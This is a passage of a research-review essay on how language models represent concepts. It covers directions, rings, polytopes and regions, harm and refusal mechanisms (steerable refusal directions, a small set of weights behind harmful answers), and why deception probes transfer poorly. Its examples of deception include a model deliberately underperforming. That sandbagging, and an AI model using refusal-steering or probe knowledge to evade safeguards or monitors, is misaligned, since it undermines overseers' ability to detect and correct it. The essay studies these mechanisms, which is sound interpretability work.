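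The best recent case for a single direction concerns how concrete a noun is. In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) asked four language models to rate how concrete a noun was in each of a set of Wikipedia sentences, on a scale of 1 to 5. At every layer, they subtracted the average activation vector for 2,116 sentences with abstract nouns from the average for 2,256 sentences with concrete nouns. They then used singular value decomposition to find the one direction that best summarised these differences across the layers.

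Ghosh and Jiang tested the direction on 500 pairs of sentences that use the same noun literally and figuratively, such as "a broken window" and "a window of opportunity". It separated the two uses with an AUROC of about 0.90 from the middle layers onwards. The AUROC in those layers fell when they used two, three or four directions instead of one.

That fall is weak evidence that the other directions carry no information about concreteness, because Ghosh and Jiang averaged the projections instead of fitting a classifier to them. Suppose one projection is 1 for literal uses and 0 for figurative ones, and another is the reverse. Each separates the uses perfectly, but their average is ½ for every sentence, so its AUROC is 0.5. This kind of cancellation is possible because singular value decomposition doesn't fix the sign of a direction.

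Without further training, the single direction also worked on existing collections of figurative language. In Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.96 on idioms and metaphors, compared with 0.95 to 0.99 for classifiers trained on full activation vectors. The gap was larger on one collection of metonymy, in which a word stands for something related to it, as when "the church" means its members. The direction scored 0.86 on that collection and the full classifier 0.96, so the direction does not capture all of what the model represents about figurative use.

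Llama rewrote 71 of 100 figurative sentences literally when the direction was added to its activations, up from 42. Subtracting the direction led it to make only 12 of 100 literal sentences figurative, up from none. Ghosh and Jiang warn that the direction may also contain properties that only correlate with concreteness.

Steering is often less regular than a simple version of the hypothesis predicts. If one direction controlled a concept, two steering vectors at the same angle to it should work about equally well. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that such vectors can have different effects in practice. They still assume that concepts have directions, but not that the directions of independent concepts are at right angles. If a layer encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, as in superposition, those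 directions can't all be at right angles. Any part of a steering vector that doesn't lie along the intended change then affects other concepts, which may help or hinder the change. An unreliable steering vector therefore doesn't prove that the concept has no direction.

### Rings and cones

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need several dimensions. Any group of unrelated directions spans a subspace, so they used a stricter definition that excludes reducible features. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, might be independent. Separate directions for dog breeds would never be active together, so a disjunctive class with one detector per subclass doesn't count as a multi-dimensional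 feature.

Days of the week are the best-known candidate for an irreducible feature. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day d at

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

The squares of the two coordinates always add up to 1, so the coordinates aren't independent, and no rotation changes this. One coordinate also can't keep the days in order. On the horizontal axis, Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62, and Wednesday and Saturday are both at −0.22. A different axis could give all seven days different values, but the values would still rise over part of the weekly cycle and fall over the rest.

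Engels and colleagues found such rings in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping SAE latents with similar directions. They also gave models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In early layers, they replaced a day's position on the ring with another day's and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. This shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 has the ring too but answered only 8 questions correctly, so a model can have a ring without being able to calculate with it.

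The ring may not be continuous. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) took the activation vector for a day in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and moved it around the ring in small steps. The model's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the positions between days represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found such shifts too, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When a model had to predict the hour of an event, moving the day halfway to its neighbour changed the prediction by at most a little over a minute. A shift of the same size outside the plane of the ring changed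 it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days of the week are seven separate states arranged in a circle. The circle still takes two dimensions, but seven small regions describe it better than a continuous curve does. They also cite work by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama reasons about cyclic concepts by adding in base 10 rather than using the circle. The evidence that models calculate with the circle is therefore mixed.

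A ring distinguishes the days from each other, but it needn't contain anything that they share. If its centre is at the origin, the seven vectors add up to zero, so no direction can have a positive projection for every day. However, Engels and colleagues found a further dimension, which they describe as intensity, that sets the radius of the ring. The overall shape is then closer to a cone. In simplified form, it is

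h = r × (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7), 1), with r > 0

The third coordinate is r for every day. It would be a shared feature of the class "day of the week" if it stayed low for other words and later layers used it, but the ring experiments don't test this.

Two studies in which the radius varied provide evidence for the cone. When Engels and colleagues moved a day's vector to other positions in the plane, including inside and outside the ring, Mistral's answer changed with the angle. Gupta and colleagues used prompts that express doubt, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activation vectors mostly stayed near the angle of one of the two days and moved inwards. At an even split between the days, their radius was 21 to 27 per cent smaller than with prompts that expressed no doubt. Neither study tested the table's stronger prediction, that adding two days' vectors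 gives another vector that the model treats as a day.

### Polytopes

The word-pair method needs a contrast, such as male and female, but a class such as "animal" has no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the linear representation hypothesis to such classes in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They represent each member of a class as a vector, and the class as the polytope with these vectors as its corners. In the simplest case, the polytope is a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four. According to their poster, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, this requires, roughly, that the model can produce every possible division of probability among the members.

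*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) points out that a simplex also describes neural collapse. In neural collapse each corner is the average of a whole class, whereas in the polytope account the corners are all members of one category.

The treatment of hierarchies brings back a shared direction. If a is the vector for "animal" and m is the vector for "mammal", then m − a is at right angles to a. It follows that

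a·m = a·a + a·(m − a) = a·a

The same holds for birds and fish, so every kind of animal has the same projection onto a, and the corners of the polytope differ only in other directions. Park and colleagues tested these predictions in Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in hierarchies.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reply to this work, reports that the right angles and polytopes occur "practically everywhere, even at places they should not". For example, they can occur when three unrelated words have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and an invented category has their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), as its vector. The first word minus the average is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓). Its dot product with the average is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the two vectors are at right angles. The three words also form a triangle, which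 is a simple polytope.

The same thing happens with any number of vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors are usually nearly at right angles. Evidence for the polytope account therefore has to show that real categories differ from arbitrary groups of words, for example in how the model responds to blends of their members.

### Regions with their own directions

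Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe activation space as a collection of regions, each with its own centre and its own directions of variation. They use a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model in which an activation vector arises in three steps:

1. Choose region k with probability π_k and start at its centre, μ_k.
2. Draw a short list of numbers, z, from a normal distribution and move along the region's own directions, the columns of W_k, by those amounts.
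3. Add independent noise to every coordinate.

The result is

h = μ_k + W_k z + noise

Each region is a cloud of points that stretches further in some directions than in others. Its covariance matrix, which describes this shape, is C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ contains the noise variances. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the observed activation vectors as probable as possible.

To find out which region an activation vector came from, we use Bayes' rule:

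P(k | h) = π_k N(h | μ_k, C_k) / Σ_j π_j N(h | μ_j, C_j)

Here N is the density of a region's cloud at h. Suppose a plane contains two equally common regions. Region A is centred at (0, 0), with a variance of 9 horizontally and 1 vertically. Region B is centred at (4, 0), with the two variances swapped. The point (2.5, 0) is nearer to the centre of B, but it is 0.8 standard deviations from the centre of A and 1.5 from that of B. Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.69, whereas k-means would assign the point to B because it compares only distances to the centres.

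The model then estimates where the point lies within its region. If the noise has a variance of 1, W for region A is the single column (√8, 0). The best estimate puts the point at (2.22, 0) and treats the remaining 0.28 as noise. When a region has several directions, we can rotate them without changing the cloud, so only the subspace they span is meaningful.

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve such models on activations from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the twelve had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region, and learned from 100 million activation vectors. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, while others were broad, such as one for film genres.

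Several neighbouring regions often covered one broad concept. Emotions, for example, had separate regions for narrower topics such as happiness and surprise. A language model compared the themes of 670 regions with those of their three nearest neighbours. It classified 61 per cent as sharing a theme with at least one neighbour and 20 per cent as sharing a theme with all three.

Researchers choose the number of regions, as they do the size of an SAE's dictionary, and in Gemma a larger number produced narrower regions. A mixture can also divide one continuous cloud into several regions if the cloud is curved or varies in more than ten directions. Finding several regions for emotions therefore doesn't show that emotions lack a common direction.

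Shafran and colleagues compared MFA with other methods on tasks that require finding the part of the activations that carries a particular piece of information, such as which continent a place is in. An intervention on that part alone should then change the model's answer. The comparison included two supervised methods: masking, which learns which units to select, and DAS, which learns a subspace by training on interventions. The accuracies for Gemma-2-2B, in per cent, were:

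| Information | SAE | MFA | Masking | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |

In Llama, MFA also did better than SAEs on all four tasks, but it did better than DAS only on continents. When Shafran and colleagues restricted MFA to the centres of the regions in Gemma, its accuracy stayed at 86 per cent on continents but fell from 80 to 39 per cent on answer positions. The choice of region therefore encodes the continent, while the answer position depends largely on where the activation vector lies within its region.

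Moving activations towards the centre of a region also steered the models better than SAE latents in most settings, and in Gemma the median score roughly doubled. Prompting and ReFT-r1, a supervised method that learns one direction, did better still.

The regions were also easier to interpret. When parts were weighted by the size of their contribution, 96 per cent of an MFA's description of an activation vector was interpretable, compared with 29 per cent for SAEs. However, the two were judged differently. A language model checked whether each SAE latent's published description fitted the context, while people checked whether the examples nearest to a position within a region had something in common.

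### Two comparisons of methods

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on six concepts that each have many values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. Each method produces a shape in activation space that is meant to contain the concept. The researchers picked random points from the shape, moved a model's activations towards them and examined the text the model wrote. A good shape for "animal" should lead to text about many different animals. The overall score runs from 0 to 2 and also depends on fluency and whether the model still follows its instructions.

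In Gemma-3-1B, the two methods that find a single direction scored 0.68 and 1.04 on average. SAE latents scored 0.99, MFA 1.40, and five kinds of subspace between 1.54 and 1.59. These subspaces were offset from the origin by the average activation vector of the concept's members (b in the table of accounts), and most of their advantage came from this offset. Sampling in random directions around the average scored 1.39, though it did much worse in the other three models. For the days of the week, a smooth curve through the seven averages scored 1.93 in Gemma-3-27B, the best result for that model, but flat subspaces did better in Llama-3.1-8B. No method consistently did better than asking for the concept in the prompt.

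These scores are compatible with animals sharing a direction. Such a direction can distinguish animals from other things without specifying which animal, so it would score poorly for variety. The benefit of including the offset b is also consistent with a shared component, since b is part of every sampled point. But b also contains whatever is common to ordinary text, so removing it may worsen the results for reasons unrelated to animals.

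Appapogu and colleagues didn't fully test the region account either. They chose a single MFA region for each concept, although Shafran and colleagues had found that a broad concept often covers several. With one region for all the days of the week, MFA scored 0.32 in Llama.

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, examined whether a subspace contains all the information about a concept and nothing else. They train probes to measure four things:

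- Retention is how accurately a probe reads the concept inside the subspace.
- Leakage is how accurately a probe reads it from what remains after removing the subspace.
- Purity is the error rate of a probe that tries to read a different concept inside the subspace.
- Interference is that probe's error rate after removing the subspace.

Researchers used short biographies to estimate a subspace for gender in the language model BERT, once from the weights of a logistic regression and once with LEACE, a method for erasing concepts. Each subspace retained as much gender information as the full activation vector. When they removed the LEACE subspace, a probe could read almost no gender information from what was left, but when they removed the logistic regression subspace, much of it remained. A subspace from which we can read a concept perfectly therefore may not be the only one that contains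 it.

A subspace that fits some members of a class can miss others. In HuBERT, a speech model, Naowarat and colleagues estimated a subspace for speaker identity from 40 people, and it worked poorly for 40 new ones. The erasure method LEACE guarantees that no linear information about the speaker remains in the data used to fit it, but this guarantee didn't extend to the new speakers. A subspace estimated from 1,172 speakers, with up to 700 dimensions, worked better but contained more information about speech sounds.

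### When the accounts conflict

Several regions can lie on the same side of one plane, so a region account and a separating direction can both be correct. Suppose the members of a class form three small clusters with centres at (3, 4), (3, 0) and (3, −4), and all non-members lie close to the vertical axis. The clusters are separate regions because the space between them is empty. But the direction (1, 0) still separates the class perfectly, since horizontal coordinates are near 3 for members and near 0 for non-members. The centres also lie in a polytope, here a line segment, and in the cone spanned by the two outer centres.

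The accounts conflict if the cluster at (3, 0) belongs to a different class. Its centre is halfway between the centres of the other two, so any weighted sum that exceeds a threshold for both of them also exceeds it for the middle one. The region account still works, but no single direction can separate the class, and the polytope and cone fail because they contain non-members.

A polytope can also contain only members but have non-members on every side. One plane can't separate such a class, but several can enclose it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* combines directions and regions in this way. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and a concept is the region where all its attributes are above their thresholds.

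Even when a separating direction exists, it may reveal little about the network. Cover's theorem implies that, in a mixture with 1,000 regions, a plane could separate 20 regions picked at random just as it could separate the regions for emotions.

Intervening in a region left out of the search is more informative. If removing a direction found using the happiness and anger regions also stops the model from treating an input in the surprise region as emotional, the regions probably share a feature.

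## How language models group harmful requests

Requests for help with fraud, weapons or harassment have little in common, but developers train language models to refuse all of them. A model could learn a separate detector for each kind of harm and combine their results only in its output, or it could first compute one variable for harm in general. Researchers have looked for such a variable at three stages: when a model detects that a request is harmful, when it selects a refusal, and when it writes a harmful answer.

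Different kinds of harmful requests share the model's decision to refuse, but the wording of the refusal can vary. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compares this wording across categories of harm. Refusals about suicide and self-harm contained the most empathy and apology, while explicit statements that the model would not comply were most common in refusals about sexual and violent harm.

### Specific features that feed general ones

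*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. The researchers trained a replacement for the parts of the model that process each token position separately. The replacement has 30 million features, which resemble the latents of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between features.

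Each graph describes the replacement model, not the original, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or activating features in the original model. They also copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed, so a graph can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from those prompts.

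Claude 3.5 Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I", so the researchers traced back the features that contributed to that word. When a user asks directly how to make a bomb, features for bombs and weapons combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which then activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. These request features, together with features for a conversation between a user and an assistant, activate a group of features for harmful requests and refusals.

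Lindsey and colleagues also estimated how features are connected across prompts. They traced connections back from one general "harmful request" feature and found features for particular harms, such as backdoors in computer security. The specific features are active mostly in ordinary text, like that used in pretraining. The general ones respond to many kinds of harmful request, typically in conversations, the format used in fine-tuning. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. The researchers therefore suggest that the model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning connects them to general features that lead to a refusal.

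A feature of this kind would act like neuron C in the stripe network, or like the central unit in Yudkowsky's example, but it's unclear whether any one feature responds to every kind of harmful request. Lindsey and colleagues made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features, in several loose groups, were consistently influential when the model refused. A feature with a high average may have mattered for all 200 prompts or only for many of them. Finding dozens of features doesn't rule out a single shared direction, because a dictionary can split one direction into dozens of latents. The researchers compare the arrangement to a funnel and leave open how narrow it gets. They think it is more complicated than one yes/no classifier, perhaps closer to a cone.

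Their account of training has better evidence. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used OLMo-3, whose developers also publish its intermediate versions. A three-dimensional subspace for moral content formed early. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, its directions had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with the directions at the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning then rotated them once, by about 40 degrees.

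The refusal direction, which is the average activation vector for refused requests minus the average for answered ones, developed differently. The pretrained model's direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the finished model's, about twice what matched random directions reach, so pretraining produced at most a weak precursor. The cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 late pretraining versions, which suggests that more pretraining wouldn't have produced the finished direction.

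### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked whether recognising harm and deciding to refuse are the same thing inside a model. A chat model receives the user's instruction followed by a few fixed tokens that mark where its answer should begin. The researchers compared activation vectors at the last instruction token with those at the last fixed token, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Attention gives both positions access to the whole instruction.

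Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the two properties are hard to separate. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the exceptions. Some harmful requests got an answer, and some harmless ones got a refusal, such as a question about the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company". At each position and layer, the researchers calculated the average activation vector for refused harmful requests, μ_R, and for answered harmless ones, μ_A. They then gave each exception, with activation vector h, the score

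s = cos(h, μ_R) − cos(h, μ_A)

A positive score means that the request lies closer to the refused harmful ones. On average, the exceptions fell as follows:

| Exception | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the fixed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | closer to refused harmful | closer to answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | closer to answered harmless | closer to refused harmful |

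The first position therefore groups requests mainly by harmfulness and the second mainly by refusal. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers. In the same model, a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

Adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests can make a model refuse them. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". When they added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests, the answers shifted from "No" towards "Certainly". A direction that only encouraged refusal should not cause this shift, so the result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment of the request.

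The evidence that the refusal direction doesn't affect the model's judgment of harmfulness is weaker. The model mostly still answered "No" when the researchers added this direction, but "No" is also a typical refusal word. If the direction had made the requests seem more harmful while also making words like "No" more likely, the two effects could have cancelled out. The researchers also applied the refusal direction to all tokens, including the question, but applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question.

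### Do different harms share a harmfulness direction?

Zhao and colleagues then calculated the harmfulness and refusal directions separately for each category of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for the other categories. For the refusal directions, the average was 0.89. The researchers conclude that the harmfulness direction is specific to each category, while the refusal direction is much the same across categories.

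But a cosine of 0.6 is hard to interpret, because each direction runs from an average for harmless requests to an average for one category. Suppose that the harmless average is (0, 0, 1) and that two unrelated categories have averages of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The two directions are

(1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1)

Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 0.5, even though they share only the step away from harmless requests. A cosine of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that the categories have anything else in common.

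The refusal directions are still unusually similar under a stricter comparison. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations just before the answer vary in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four models, and unrelated directions are more likely to look similar in so small a space. But in the three models where he tested this, 95 per cent of random pairs had a cosine below about 0.4 or 0.5, well below the refusal directions' average of 0.89.

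A steering experiment tells us more about harmfulness than the cosines do. Zhao and colleagues took harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence, subtracted a harmfulness direction from the activations, and again asked Qwen2 whether the request could cause harm. The more often it answered "No", the more the direction had changed its judgment:

| Direction subtracted | "No" answers (per cent) |
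|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100 |
| Adult content | 100 |
| Average over all categories | 52 |
| Political campaigning | 32 |

The paper calls these percentages refusal rates because it counts "No" as a refusal word, but the model was answering a question about harm rather than declining a request.

If every category relied on one direction, the average should have worked about as well as the category's own direction. Its 52 per cent suggests that the judgment depends partly on something specific to the category. However, some of the shortfall could arise because subtracting the average is a weaker intervention. Ten vectors of equal length with pairwise cosines of 0.6 have an average that is 20 per cent shorter, so it removes less unless it is rescaled. The result for adult content also shows that one category's direction can work fully on another. The categories may form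 a few families, with hate and adult content in one and political campaigning further away. This would fit the loose groups in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the percentages come from one model and one test category, at whichever layer gave the best result.

Zhao and colleagues also used the averages as a detector, which labels a request harmful if it is closer to the harmful average. They tested it on a collection of texts that OpenAI had sorted by type of harm. With Qwen2, it detected only 21.5 per cent of the sexual texts. Adding a small number of examples from that category, such as 50, raised this to 94.1 per cent. This also suggests that the categories differ, though the style of the texts probably contributed to the low initial score, since many weren't clear instructions.

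The same detector found 82.3 per cent of the sexual texts in Llama 2 without any added examples. The researchers suggest that it generalised better because Llama 2's harmfulness directions are more alike. But on another collection it labelled only 35.3 per cent of the safe texts as safe, so it may have found more of the harmful texts because it labelled most texts harmful.

### What the decision to refuse depends on

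Refusal directions are less alike when the reasons for refusing vary more. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of requests, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between the sets' refusal directions were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Most of the sets used the same harmless requests for comparison, which would give even unrelated groups cosines close to these. The directions for safety and content rules were closer to each other than to the rest.

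Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. As the strength increased, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The directions differed more in how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing information. A sparse autoencoder likewise had a core of latents common to many kinds of refusal and others tied to particular kinds. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) treats the differences in style as established and extends the tests to requests for a model to disclose its own instructions.

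Different directions can have the same effect if later layers use only a part that they share. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but adding either one raises the first coordinate by 1. If the decision to refuse depends on the first coordinate and the wording on the second, both vectors cause a refusal, but with different wording. Because cosines between the directions can't reveal such a shared variable, Joad and colleagues needed to steer the model to find evidence of it.

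Reblitz-Richardson tested what OLMo-3 uses to decide whether to refuse a request. In 42 pairs of matched requests, he copied part of the activations from one request to the other, starting with a single direction for harm and then adding more of the moral subspace. As the copied part grew, the model's moral judgments followed it more closely, but its refusals did not change further after the first direction. About three quarters of the influence on refusal came from outside the moral subspace, so the harm direction is only one of the inputs to the decision.

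This is the best evidence here for a single direction that affects whether a model refuses. But other models may work differently. Less thorough tests suggested that Llama's refusals draw on broader moral content, and the result for Qwen was unclear.

### A small set of weights for harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied the production of harmful text. They worked with weights instead of activations, in three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each weight W, they estimated how setting it to zero would change the loss L on a harmful answer, which is high when the model gives that answer a low probability:

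change in L ≈ −W × ∂L/∂W

A large positive change means that the weight helps produce the answer. The researchers set the highest-ranked weights to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. The weights set to zero made up between 0.0005 and 0.001 per cent of all weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

Harmful answers became much less common and less useful, while most other abilities changed little. The models also became more cautious, but that doesn't fully explain the drop in harmful answers, which persisted in tests that removed refusal as a factor. Setting the same number of random weights of similar size to zero had almost no effect. The method doesn't isolate every ability. When the researchers used it to remove factual knowledge, the ability to write harmful answers declined at about the same rate.

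Weights found with one category of harmful requests also reduced harmful answers in other categories. For instance, weights found with malware requests affected hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The researchers had removed requests that belonged to both the category used to find the weights and the category tested. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other, but hardly overlapped with the set for trivia questions.

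Harmful answers can depend on the same weights without sharing an internal feature. Suppose the network for "exactly one is on" computed its output as w × (h₁ + h₂). Setting w to zero would remove the label from both members, although they activate different hidden units and nothing combines them before the readout. The weights Orgad and colleagues found could likewise belong to a step that all harmful answers pass through, whatever features led to it. The researchers claim only that the weights are necessary, since a model with only those weights doesn't work. They make a stronger claim in their conference abstract, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, by calling the mechanism "unified".

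Training to avoid harmful answers makes these weights easier to separate from the rest. In OLMo-3, the researchers measured how far they could reduce harmful answers while losing at most ten percentage points on trivia questions, again with refusal ruled out. The reduction was 38.5 per cent after fine-tuning on example answers. It rose to 94.1 per cent after the next stage, which trains the model to prefer some answers to others. This stage may have concentrated something that was more scattered before, though the researchers didn't vary it on its own.

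They also ranked weights for refusing harmful requests, explaining why the requests are harmful, and detecting them. Any two of the four sets shared at most about 3 per cent of their combined weights. Models without the weights for harmful answers could still refuse and explain, and mostly still detect harm. However, Llama called 32 per cent of harmless requests harmful, up from 2 per cent. The researchers also found no way to remove detection from Llama without damaging its general abilities. Writing harmful text and recognising it are therefore largely, but not completely, separate in these models.

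### The same harm in different languages

A harmful request in Hindi may share no words with its English translation. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) compared how Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major languages of India, represents harmful requests in different languages. They calculated a harm direction for each language from 100 pairs of a harmful request and a similar harmless one, translated into six languages. In the middle of the network, the English direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the other directions, which averaged 0.95 with one another.

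Each language has its own harmless requests, which avoids the problem of a common harmless average. But because all six languages have the same mixture of harms, the cosines show only that language makes little difference to the direction, not whether fraud and harassment share one.

The direction also affects the model's behaviour. When Kompella and Mahajan added it at every step of writing, the model refused 65 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4 per cent of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13 per cent of the harmful requests.

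The change in activations that accompanies a refusal is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, as Zhao and colleagues found in other models, and it is largest in the last layers. Sarvam-30B sends each token to a few of 128 small networks called experts. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts most closely associated with harm in each language. To measure the overlap between two languages, they divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on either list. The overlap between English and the other languages was 0.43 in the middle of the network and 0.03 in the last layer, which is no more than chance. The model thus recognises harm in a similar way in all six languages but produces refusals with different experts. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) also attributes differences in safety between languages to the stage that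 produces refusals.

### Different stages, and one open disagreement

Harmful answers can depend on shared weights even if harmfulness directions differ between categories, because the weights a model uses to write an answer are mostly different from those it uses to read a request, as Orgad and colleagues found. Both results are also compatible with directions being shared across languages, since a model could have one direction for fraud and another for harassment, each the same in English and Hindi.

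The remaining disagreement is about how models recognize harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that respond to many kinds of harmful request, while in Qwen2 an average harmfulness direction worked only about half the time on one category. Differences between the models could explain this, but both results could also hold in a single network. If specific features feed general ones over several layers, a direction calculated from averages at one layer will mix the two, and its effect on another category will depend on the proportions.

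A swap like the one between a greyhound and a terrier could help settle whether a general "harmful request" feature has the same role for fraud and harassment. If it does, copying the feature's value from a fraud request to a harassment request should leave the model's judgment unchanged.

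## Why deception detectors transfer poorly between kinds of deception

A deception detector is usually a linear probe that predicts from a language model's activations whether the model is deceiving someone. Such a probe can be almost perfect on the kind of deception in its training data and no better than guessing on another kind. One possible reason is that cases of deception, like games, share only a family resemblance, so there is no single feature for a probe to find.

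### What deceptive answers have in common

Models can deceive in different ways. A model playing a company's spokesperson might deny a fault it knows about. Another might leave out the one fact a customer needs, although everything it writes is true. A third might invent an academic citation. A fourth might deliberately get wrong a maths problem it can solve, to seem less capable, which misleads people about the model more than about mathematics.

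All four models may intend to mislead, but a network needn't represent that intention with one variable. Researchers also define deception differently. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, try to detect only statements that the model believes to be false. That excludes misleading omissions, which Luikham (2026) counts as deception in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*.

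### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied instruction-pair probes, a common kind of deception detector. They trained each probe in four steps:

1. Insert a short factual statement, such as one about the size of blue whales, as the model's answer.
2. Run the model with a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) telling it to pretend to be honest, and again with one telling it to pretend to be deceptive.
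3. Average the activation vectors over the tokens of the answer, leaving out the last five so that the probe can't see whether the statement turns out to be true.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which system prompt the model received.

The answer is the same in both runs, so the probe can learn only what the system prompt changes.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the system prompts, facts, layer and choice of tokens. The system prompts accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, and none of the other three accounted for more than 3 per cent. In Llama 3.3 70B, the system prompts accounted for 71.0 per cent. The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of the answer. But the two prompts are the only source of contrast in the training data, so they would have the largest effect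 regardless of what they made the model represent.

They then wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, including concealment, bluffing and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets of answers that the model had written itself:

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| The single probe that did best on validation data | 0.721 |
| The best type-specific probe for each dataset, chosen after the fact | 0.797 |

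Choosing the best of 16 probes separately for each dataset raises the average score even if the probes differ only by chance. But some of the differences were real. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance.

The probes for six of the types, including evasion, exaggeration and forgery, also gave very similar scores, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.97. On artificial datasets for each type, the matching probe was among the best three in only 8 of 16 cases. Natarajan and colleagues accept that the probes may partly detect a general intention to deceive.

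A probe trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets. Matching the prompt to the dataset closed only about a third of the gap between an AUROC of 0.689 and that level. Differences between types of deception therefore explain at most part of the failure. The rest could come from the difference between obeying an instruction to deceive and deceiving for some other reason, or from cues specific to each dataset that only a probe trained on it can use.

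The generic probe did worst on a set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs. Its AUROC there was 0.374, while a probe for dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. In one example, the prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation, but the model answered truthfully. The generic probe classified the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that this probe may react to a model telling the truth when its role calls for a lie.

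### Does the Gemma 3 study rule out a single direction?

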